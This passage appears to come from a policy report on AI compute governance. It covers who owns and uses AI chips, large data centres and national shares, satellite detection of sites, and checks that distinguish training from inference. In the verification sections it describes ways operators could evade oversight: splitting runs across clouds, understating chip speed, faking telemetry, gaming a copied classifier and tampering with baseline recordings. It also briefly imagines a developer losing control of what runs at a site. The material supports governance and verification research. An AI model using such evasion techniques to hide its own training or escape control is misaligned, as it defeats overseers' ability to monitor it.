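The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo to investors in which OpenAI put its rival's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists possible reasons for the mismatch, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year. If Anthropic's compute had been proportional to its spending, it would have had the equivalent of about 730,000 H100 chips, and the five developers'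 share would fall from 38 to 35 per cent.

The figure for Google DeepMind depends on how Google divides its chips, which Google has only partly disclosed. Google's chief financial officer said about half of the company's AI compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half, or 46 per cent overall (0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 57). Google had about 3.4 million H100e running, so DeepMind's share was about 1.6 million. Epoch AI says this estimate involves a lot of guesswork, so the interval in the table is wide.

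Most of the world's AI compute was therefore used for other purposes. Meta and Google use much of it to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers train their own models, and cloud customers run open-weight ones. An inspector who visited only the five frontier developers would miss all of this. It would be better to start with the chips' owners, because hyperscalers own most of the chips, regardless of who uses them.

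Some copies of a frontier developer's models also run on chips outside its control. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks this might take up to about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. The estimate for OpenAI probably excludes these chips. Instructing OpenAI to stop a model would not by itself stop the copies Microsoft runs.

### Sites

Epoch AI also keeps a database of large AI data centres. It finds and measures them from satellite images, permits and company statements. The five largest by compute in Epoch AI's latest edition, from late 2026, are all in the United States:

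| Site | Chip owner | Power for computing equipment (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 has more than twice the compute that New Carlisle had when it held the record in March 2026. New Carlisle uses more power than Abilene but has less compute, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's newer ones. The power figures are estimates, about 80 per cent of which should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

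Even sites this large each hold a small share of the world's AI compute. New Carlisle, the main campus of Project Rainier, Amazon's programme to supply Anthropic with chips, had about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Half of the 16 million H100e then running would have filled 16 campuses of that size.

No other site was as large at the time. According to Epoch AI, the ten largest sites it knew of at the end of 2025 had about 2.6 million H100e between them, 16 per cent of the world's running compute. The tenth had only about 150,000, and it would have taken another 36 sites of that size to reach 8 million, half the world's total. That half was therefore spread over at least 46 sites, unless Epoch AI had missed some very large ones. The number was probably much higher, because the remaining sites get progressively smaller.

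The latest data also suggest that AI compute is concentrated. Epoch AI's database of data centres covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Its *Methodology* estimates that these sites account for 45 per cent of the AI compute in use worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 78 per cent. Most of the missing compute is probably at sites that are older, smaller or outside the United States, because Epoch AI focuses on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later.

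Ownership of AI compute can be much more concentrated than its location. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, yet none of the five largest sites is Google's. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI's data included 13 operating Google sites with between 47,000 and 310,000 H100e each. Together they had about 1.6 million H100e, less than half of what Google already had running at the end of 2025. A regulator could contact Google about all of its chips but would have to visit dozens of sites to inspect them.

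Compute hasn't clearly become more concentrated by site, even though the largest campuses have grown. The record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year, but the world's total AI compute also roughly tripled in 2025. The largest site held about 3 per cent of the total at the end of that year, and its share would grow only slowly if both rates continued. Even larger sites are under construction, such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028, nearly twice the current power of Colossus 2.

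Premise 2 seems much more plausible if it covers only sites that can train a frontier model. At the end of May 2026, Epoch AI's data included 16 sites with at least 145,000 H100e, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. Fifteen were in the United States, and their chips belonged to six companies (the five hyperscalers and SpaceXAI). The other was DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia. Epoch AI does not name the owner of its chips.

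A government that wanted to watch for training runs of this size could start from those 16 sites. It would still have to look for sites that Epoch AI had missed, and for developers who link several smaller sites. It could not make a similar list for inference, because running a single copy of a model takes so few chips.

### Countries

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 clusters, of whose total computing performance the United States had about 75 per cent and China about 15 per cent. Epoch AI, which maintained the database but has since retired it, estimated that the database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster capacity in March 2025, but thought the distribution broadly representative. *Compute Power by Geography*, an anonymous tally of the same data published by Visuals for Humans, puts the United States at 77.6 per cent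 and China at 10.8 per cent, counting only clusters whose location and performance are known.

There seems to be no equally direct count for 2026. Epoch AI's newer figures record who owns chips but not where they are, and American companies often build abroad. By those figures, the hyperscalers own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, CoreWeave 4 per cent and SpaceXAI 3 per cent, so American companies own at least 78 per cent. The US government could therefore send an order to the owners of more than three-quarters of the supply, including some chips abroad.

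China's share is just over 5 per cent, or about a million H100e. That share is far below the 15 per cent in Pilz and colleagues' data, partly because the two figures measure different things and partly because China's share has been falling. The official count also excludes smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips would bring Chinese owners' total to between 1.3 million and 2.6 million H100e, or roughly 7 to 13 per cent of all chips sold. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which the figures count under the cloud companies that own them.

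Nobody outside China seems to have a firm count of the country's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate.

The known Chinese sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e, less than 6 per cent of Colossus 2. (Epoch AI gave 7 per cent in early November, when its estimate for Colossus 2 was lower.) The campus uses Huawei's own chips and gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, while Colossus 2 gets nearly 1,200. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger, with about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. Together the two sites could repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days, but neither quite could alone.

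China's AI compute could grow quickly if the United States allows more chip exports. The United States has licensed exports of Nvidia's H200, which has the same rated speed as the H100, but shipments had not begun by January 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million is also about three times what Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

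The Gulf matters mostly for what companies are building there. G42, an Emirati company, will own the chips at Stargate UAE, and OpenAI will use them. In mid-2026 Epoch AI expected the site to have about 250,000 H100e by December and 2 million by the start of 2028, which is more than any site has now. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia is much further along, with about 280,000 H100e in the spring of 2026. A November edition of the database ranked it fifth in the world by power, with 473 megawatts, though Epoch AI did not then have Meta's Prometheus in the top five.

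### Who controls Colossus 1

The company that owns a data centre and the company that uses its compute can be different. SpaceXAI owns and operates Colossus 1 in Memphis, xAI's first large data centre, but in May 2026 Anthropic, a direct competitor, agreed to rent all of its compute. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts this at 276,000 H100 equivalents and 340 megawatts. Quartz (2026) reported the two companies' own figures of more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts. Anthropic is also renting part of Colossus 2 and will pay up to $15 billion a year for both. In 2025 it spent less than half that amount on all its cloud computing.

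If a government wanted to stop one of Anthropic's models, it would have to order Anthropic to do it. Ordering SpaceXAI to cut off the chips at Colossus 1 would not be enough, because Anthropic has the weights and could run the model on other chips it rents from Amazon and Google. If the government wanted to close the site, perhaps because Anthropic had lost control of what was running on it, it would have to order SpaceXAI, which has people in the building, to do so.

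Oversight would also involve both companies. SpaceXAI knows how many chips there are and how much power they draw, but Anthropic decides what they do. A register that listed only owners would not have changed in May 2026, when one frontier developer's work replaced another's. A register of users would need regular updates, and Epoch AI notes that companies often keep these arrangements secret. At Colossus 2, the regulator would have to track at least three users: Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes programming tools.

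xAI powers data centres in Memphis with gas turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, reports that the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental groups sued over the turbines in April 2026, alleging that xAI lacked permits. When the NAACP asked for an emergency injunction to shut down the turbines, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. A court ruling on air pollution in Mississippi could therefore stop AI work in Tennessee, including work by a tenant that wasn't a party to the case.

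These companies are all American and answer to American authorities. At Stargate UAE, the US government could give orders to OpenAI, but the chips will belong to G42, an Emirati company, and will be located in the United Arab Emirates. An order to OpenAI might be enough to stop OpenAI's own models, but the US government would need the UAE's cooperation to stop anything else G42 chose to run there.

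### What gathers compute and what spreads it

High costs limit the number of owners. Epoch AI assumes a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networking. Very few companies can afford even one site like Colossus 2, and the largest buyers also get the discount on servers.

Frontier developers are also taking a growing share of the owners' compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if the two developers started from 20 per cent and these rates continued, their share would grow by a third each year and reach about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, since it would require a great deal of money and somebody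 else would have to give up the chips. But a rival did hand over a whole data centre, Colossus 1. If the trend continues, a government that oversees a few developers will cover much more of the world's AI compute than it would today.

Ownership could become less concentrated at the same time. Nvidia reported that in the quarter to January 2026, customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth of its data-centre business. Dozens of neoclouds now buy its chips. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, so Epoch AI will no longer be able to assign all TPUs to Google. Developers that own their chips would be easier for governments to deal with, because the same company would own the chips and decide what they do, but there would be more owners.

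Governments are also spreading AI compute more widely by promoting national AI clusters. This would partly reverse the trend Pilz and colleagues found, in which companies' share of cluster performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025 while the share of governments and universities fell. Nvidia calls the new market "sovereign AI". The term has no clear definition, but it covers projects meant to give a country other than the United States its own AI capacity. Governments back these projects, but the chips usually belong to companies, many of which are foreign neoclouds.

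Sovereign AI made up 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, or about $30 billion. At $26 billion per gigawatt, that would buy the servers for one site roughly the size of Colossus 2. Nvidia says these customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, so the chips are likely to end up under the laws of at least five countries.

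## Finding large data centres from outside

Premise 3 is that authorities can find the sites that hold AI compute, including any that their owners would rather hide. This is mostly true of sites big enough to train a frontier model, because their size and the heat they give off make them easy to spot. It is harder to show that a building contains AI chips, and harder still to show that a country has no undeclared AI data centre.

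### What a large data centre looks like

A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, which it has to release outdoors. Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by a combination of features that warehouses and factories rarely have. The cooling equipment usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in a row alongside. There is also a substation nearby, which in the United States looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. A site that starts out on its own gas turbines will usually get a grid connection later, and with it a substation. Chinese operators often put the substation inside a plain building, but the cables leaving it are still visible.

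Construction takes long enough for outsiders to notice. Sentinel-2, a European satellite whose images are free and frequent, shows land clearing and new buildings despite its low resolution. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, crews began clearing land in October 2023, and Epoch AI judges that the first building was operating by June 2025, so observers had up to 20 months' notice. Installing chips in an existing building gives no such warning.

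It is harder to tell whether a finished building is in use. At Horinger, Epoch AI searched satellite images for water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked in front and the coloured smears left by spinning fans. Infrared cameras can also record heat. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, released an image of a 700-megawatt American site and says it shows which parts were active. The company calls the site a data centre, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* identifies it as a cryptocurrency mine. A thermal image can show that machines are running but not what kind they are.

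Data centres can also be found through records and reports. In the United States, owners normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators and any gas turbines. Many local governments publish the applications, which can include blueprints, the owner's name and the capacity of each generator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also checking the records of companies that supply data centres, since these buildings need many specialised components besides chips. Social media posts and news reports can reveal a construction site, and employees can report one that their employer has concealed.

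### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI usually starts with a tip, such as a company announcement or a news report. It first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Knowing that some were in Madison County, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including some of Amazon's and Microsoft's while looking for Meta's Prometheus.

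The next step is to estimate power from cooling. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

power for computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead is there because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

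One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. Epoch AI checked this against a permit document that listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion assumes that three gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts, so the permitted flow corresponds to 212 megawatts.

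The computing equipment draws somewhat less than that. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site's peak power draw is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment, and that its cooling capacity lies between the two. The computers in this building would therefore draw between 175 and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (September 2026) estimates 237 megawatts for the whole site.

To get from power to chips, Epoch AI has to know or guess which chips are inside. It usually infers this from the owner and the date, on the assumption that chips go into use about three months after their sale. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, it then calculates

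number of chips = power for computing equipment ÷ (power per chip × 1.74).

The factor of 1.74 covers the other parts of the servers, such as memory, and the rest of the computing equipment. If each chip drew 1,000 watts, for example, it would account for 1,740 watts in total, so 237 megawatts would power about 136,000 chips. The last step is to convert the chips to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI thinks Omaha has a mixture of four models of Google's TPU, which together come to 199,000 H100e.

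Estimates of compute based on power depend heavily on the type of chip. Omaha has about 840 H100e per megawatt, but Epoch AI expects it to have about 2,290 in the third quarter of 2028, when newer TPUs will have arrived. Someone who measured the site's power correctly but assumed the wrong generation of chip could get its compute wrong by a factor of more than two.

Epoch AI gives an error margin of 1.4x for most of its power estimates, which would put Omaha between about 170 and 330 megawatts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as a known number of chips, the cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This test was not fully independent, because Epoch AI had used the same data to tune the model. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or half the prediction, though Epoch AI has not seen errors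 that large when it has identified the equipment correctly.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI publishes its formulas but, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out, does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. Outsiders can therefore check its arithmetic more easily than its identification of equipment.

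Using several kinds of evidence is the best protection against error. For Stargate Abilene in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, some from reports of the site's capacity and others from its own models of cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. An error of that size would hardly matter to a government looking for sites that can train a frontier model.

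### What Epoch AI has found, and where

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a database of 13 sites. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Adding 13 more sites by November raised the share only to 45 per cent, partly because the world's total was also growing.

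Much of the missing 55 per cent is probably at sites outside Epoch AI's chosen scope, so the figure does not measure how much AI compute is hidden. Epoch AI also has no power to demand documents, whereas a government could ask electricity companies for their customers' records and require owners to declare their sites. For a government searching its own territory, 45 per cent is therefore more like a lower limit on what it could find.

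Coverage of China is much thinner, with only three of the 86 sites. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the data, attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so a strict size limit does not explain the low count.

Limited access to documents is a more likely explanation. Satellites photograph Inner Mongolia as easily as Texas, but the permits and company statements that help Epoch AI locate and interpret American sites are harder to get elsewhere. Epoch AI did have some local evidence for Horinger, including a government announcement that a building had passed its completion check. Chinese sites are also harder for the public to follow because Epoch AI's separate *GPU Clusters* database gives full details only for clusters outside China and Hong Kong. Intelligence agencies presumably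 know more, but how much more is not public.

### How small a site satellites can find

The best public analysis of detection by size is by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. They asked at what point a data centre stops looking different from an ordinary building, assuming at first that nobody is trying to hide it. The main sign is the cooling equipment, which becomes more commonplace as the site gets smaller:

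| Compute | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common | Data centres worldwide of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between the figures above and below |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

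A site with 10,000 H100e needs about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual. A data centre with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive features visible from outside.

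Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100 equivalents and much harder to find below that. The evidence for this boundary is thin, because it comes from a single image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study does not establish the smallest site anyone could detect.

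A search for data centres must also avoid flagging too many other buildings. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in every hundred ordinary buildings, a search of a million would produce 10,000 false alarms. Someone would then have to check these against higher-resolution images and electricity records, which could eliminate many of them.

Even if satellites keep finding every data centre above 10 megawatts, the largest cluster they might miss will gain computing power every few years as chips become more efficient. Ten megawatts supports about 4,800 H100 equivalents with the Huawei chips at Horinger and nearly 12,000 with the newer Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. It would support 23,000 at the efficiency Epoch AI expects of Omaha in 2028.

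### A 20-megawatt site among ordinary data centres

A 20-megawatt site is twice Koopmanschap and Barten's boundary, so a careful search should find the building. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the site could hold about 24,000 H100e, enough to run 1,500 copies of a leading open model or to repeat Grok 4's training run in 20 months. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, then after two years the site could train a model of Grok 4's level in about ten weeks.

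The difficulty is telling AI sites from other large data centres. There were already hundreds of data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, and ordinary ones also have cooling equipment, generators and a substation. The amount of cooling relative to a building's size is a useful clue, because AI chips produce a lot of heat in a small space. At Horinger, Epoch AI counted only two of the three zones that Huawei had cleared, because the third lacked the cooling capacity that suggests AI work.

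Not every AI data centre can be identified by its cooling fans. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space, but for now an AI data centre can look ordinary even if nobody has tried to disguise it.

Electricity records are not enough to identify a large data centre. Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

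For well-known sites, Epoch AI infers which chips are inside from who owns the site. Google buys TPUs, so a new Google data centre of the right kind probably contains them. Even then, Epoch AI labels its guess that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site as "speculative". If an unfamiliar company owns a 20-megawatt site, an investigator has no buying pattern to reason from and would have to trace a delivery of chips, find a cooperative employee or go inside.

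### Showing that no site is missing

A search that finds no undeclared data centre may have missed one, so how much reassurance it gives depends on how likely it was to detect one. Koopmanschap and Barten rate each detection method for data centres of four sizes, from 100 to 100,000 H100e, but they do not turn the ratings into probabilities or estimate how the chance of discovery grows over months or years of searching.

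They are much more cautious about sites that an owner actively conceals. They think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100e, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They add that there is little research on concealment and that the uncertainty is large. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly predicts that underwater or otherwise hidden sites would be hard to find through satellite images, supplier records and inspections if their operators keep their secrets well.

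Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips cannot be traced to an owner, roughly seven times the number needed for Grok 4's training run. The true limit could be higher, because some chips with known owners may be in unknown locations.

Dividing hidden compute among many small sites makes each one harder to find, but more sites have to stay secret. Suppose a government wanted to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days at undeclared sites with 10,000 H100e each. It would need 22 sites, assuming a 1.5x penalty for distributed training, which is slightly optimistic for so many sites. If a search had a 5 per cent chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, it would have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²²). At 1 per cent per site, the chance would be 20 per cent.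 The chances would not actually be independent, since a government that can hide one site can probably hide several. Still, one discovery might be enough to expose the whole project.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying mainly on tracking chips from the factory onwards, because covert data centres may be very hard to detect. It also recommends monitoring data centres, but its approach does not depend on finding secret ones.

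Military bases are an especially hard case because the owner has a legitimate reason for secrecy. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take about 120 megawatts with chips like those at Colossus 2, or about 300 megawatts with the Huawei chips used at Horinger. Satellite images would probably show the cooling equipment in either case. But bases are unlikely to publish permits, their employees may face prison for talking, and a state can bar foreign aircraft from flying over. Outside observers might know that a base has a large computing centre but not whether it trains AI models, simulates weapons or processes intelligence.

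Barnett points out that even a state that has declared all its chips must be able to show its rivals that no significant number remains untracked. Sensitive military sites make this difficult, because a state with no AI chips on its bases may refuse inspections for the same reason as a state with many. He also warns that governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it begins. A rival would then have to estimate how many chips the bases could hold and decide whether it could accept that number.

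## Checking what a data centre's chips are used for

A government that has found a data centre still has to learn what its chips are doing, and premise 4 is that outsiders can check this. Researchers can now recognise training on a single chip with few errors. But to enforce a compute threshold, an overseer must account for nearly all the work of a very large cluster, and nobody has shown how to do that if the owner wants to cheat.

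### Three meanings of utilisation

People use "utilisation" to mean speed, occupancy or purpose, and an overseer needs to know all three.

To work out how many FLOP a set of chips performed over a given number of days, an overseer needs to know what fraction of their rated speed the chips actually sustained. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an engineer can measure this fraction by counting either every operation the chips perform or only those the model requires. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator might hide other work in the difference between the two counts.

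Occupancy is the share of chips that are running a job. An occupied chip may be using only a little of its computing capacity. Nvidia's "GPU utilisation" counter measures the share of time a chip was running any program, so it can show 100 per cent on a chip that is doing a small part of the arithmetic it could do.

Whether a stopped job could resume elsewhere depends partly on how many chips are idle. About 16 million H100e were probably running at the end of 2025. If 1 per cent of them were idle and for rent, those 160,000 H100e could run 10,000 copies of a leading open model. They could repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days only if nearly all of them worked together. A developer who lost a training cluster would therefore struggle to replace it, but someone running a single copy could move almost anywhere. Even when a data centre is full, its owner can make room by cancelling less important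 jobs.

Purpose is what the work is for, such as training, inference or something unrelated to AI. Premise 4 is mostly about purpose, which is harder to observe than occupancy or speed because training and inference use the same basic arithmetic. The three can also change independently. A cluster could be 95 per cent occupied while running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, and its owner could switch half the chips from inference to training without changing either number much.

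### Accounting for the chips' time

Scher and Thiergart recommend "compute accounting", in which the operator records what its chips have done and lets an overseer confirm a large part of the record. The operator then argues that the unconfirmed chip time is too little for a violation.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s that run at 40 per cent of their rated speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. They perform

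100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the operator can account for nine-tenths of the chips, the remaining tenth could have performed 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP unseen over 90 days. That is three times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, which 10,000 H100s would pass in 29 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the overseer would have to account for about 97 per cent of the work over 90 days, or more than 99 per cent over a year. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is much easier to police, because the overseer would need to account for about 68 per cent of the work over 90 days, or 92 per cent over a year.

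An operator could also register every chip but hide work by understating how fast the chips run. If they reach 40 per cent of their rated speed but the operator declares 30 per cent, a job reported as taking 90 days would have taken only 67.5, leaving the whole cluster free for undeclared work for the other 22.5 days. The overseer therefore has to know how fast the declared work should have run.

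### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, considers how states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. It describes six "layers", each of which could in principle establish compliance on its own:

1. Security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips do.
2. Network taps, separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips.
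3. Analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power draw, combined with trusted computers that repeat some of the declared work.
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. The work of national intelligence agencies.

Baker and his colleagues expect that operators could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other layers could start much sooner, but whistleblowing and interviews depend on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. A cheater will also look for the weakest point, so perfect checks on declared work are of little use if nobody checks for undeclared work on the same chips.

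Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how feasible various checks were and how long they would take to develop:

| Check | What the overseer sees | Feasibility | Time until ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip use with full training records | Enough to repeat the work, preferably only in encrypted form | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on network bandwidth | Cables and network equipment, but no code | High | Under 1 year |
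| Comparing chip measurements with those of approved work | Code at first, then only measurements | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Code, data and weights, inside a trusted data centre | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to the chips | Possibly operations and memory contents, depending on the design | Medium | 2–5 years |

### Reports from cloud companies

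The cheapest check uses records that already exist. A company that rents out AI chips knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long, whatever the customer does with them. A government could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report the largest orders. This needs no new technology and reveals little except names and quantities. It would show how much compute a customer could have used, but usually not what it was used for.

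A customer could get around such a rule by dividing a training run among several cloud companies. If a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP were split equally among four companies, each would see a run of only 7.5 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold. An authority that received all four reports could add them up if the customer used the same name each time. But *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that this works only if each company can recognise training on its own chips. Cloud reports also provide no independent check on Google, Meta or SpaceXAI when they train models on their own chips.

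The United States briefly had federal reporting duties of this kind. The executive order of October 2023 required reports on large training runs, and it required owners of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, to disclose its location and total computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those who trained large models, but it had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order a year later. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state, but they do not have to say how they use their chips.

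Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The duty falls on the developer, not the data centre's owner, and the Commission relies on the developer's own figure unless it investigates. Neither jurisdiction requires anyone to give the authorities a continuous account of what a large cluster is doing.

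### Telling training from inference

Training leaves physical traces that inference does not, because only training adjusts the weights. In 2026, researchers published several tests of whether an overseer could tell the two apart.

Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a classifier to distinguish training from other work. It was 98.2 per cent accurate, but mistook other work for training 3.06 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 3,000 chips would be wrongly flagged at any moment in a cluster of 100,000 that was doing no training. An overseer could probably ignore scattered flags, since a large training run would trigger them on thousands of connected chips at once.

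The two researchers also played a cheater for five rounds, testing 20 families of disguise in all and improving the classifier after each round. Some disguises mixed a little training into a lot of inference. In the last round, the cheater ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy gave a low probability of training. After the researchers had retrained the classifier on similar tricks, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent of the cases that used a trick it had not seen before. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that ran on several chips at once. Training on several chips is more relevant to frontier models, although the largest machine in the experiment had eight chips.

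These results depend on the counter readings being accurate. An operator who controls the software could report false readings or replay those of a harmless job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models not in its training data. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise, because the chip briefly draws less power while it moves data in and out of memory.

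Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four disguises, each of which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. For each disguise, they used a classifier trained on the other three, and it caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training in three of the four cases. The remaining disguise mixed ordinary inference with a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model. The classifier caught this 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent of the time after the researchers added a rule to detect the drop in power.

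An overseer doesn't have to anticipate every disguise to detect unapproved work. Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors could record how the chips behave during approved work, then watch for departures from those recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with a small model. His program was built without any examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training he had hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

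Kimpson's program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work. That is a good result for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An overseer would again have to look for many alarms occurring at once.

The greater danger is an operator who tampers with the recordings of approved work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level. His program then missed every window of one kind of hidden training and raised no extra false alarms. A test with undisguised training would not have revealed the problem, because the program still caught nearly all of it. Inspectors would therefore need to be certain of what the chips were doing during the recordings, which probably means reading the code.

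Putting a sensor on every chip in a cluster of 100,000 would be expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for the whole facility might be enough. During a training run, power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, about once a second. The researchers' program tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

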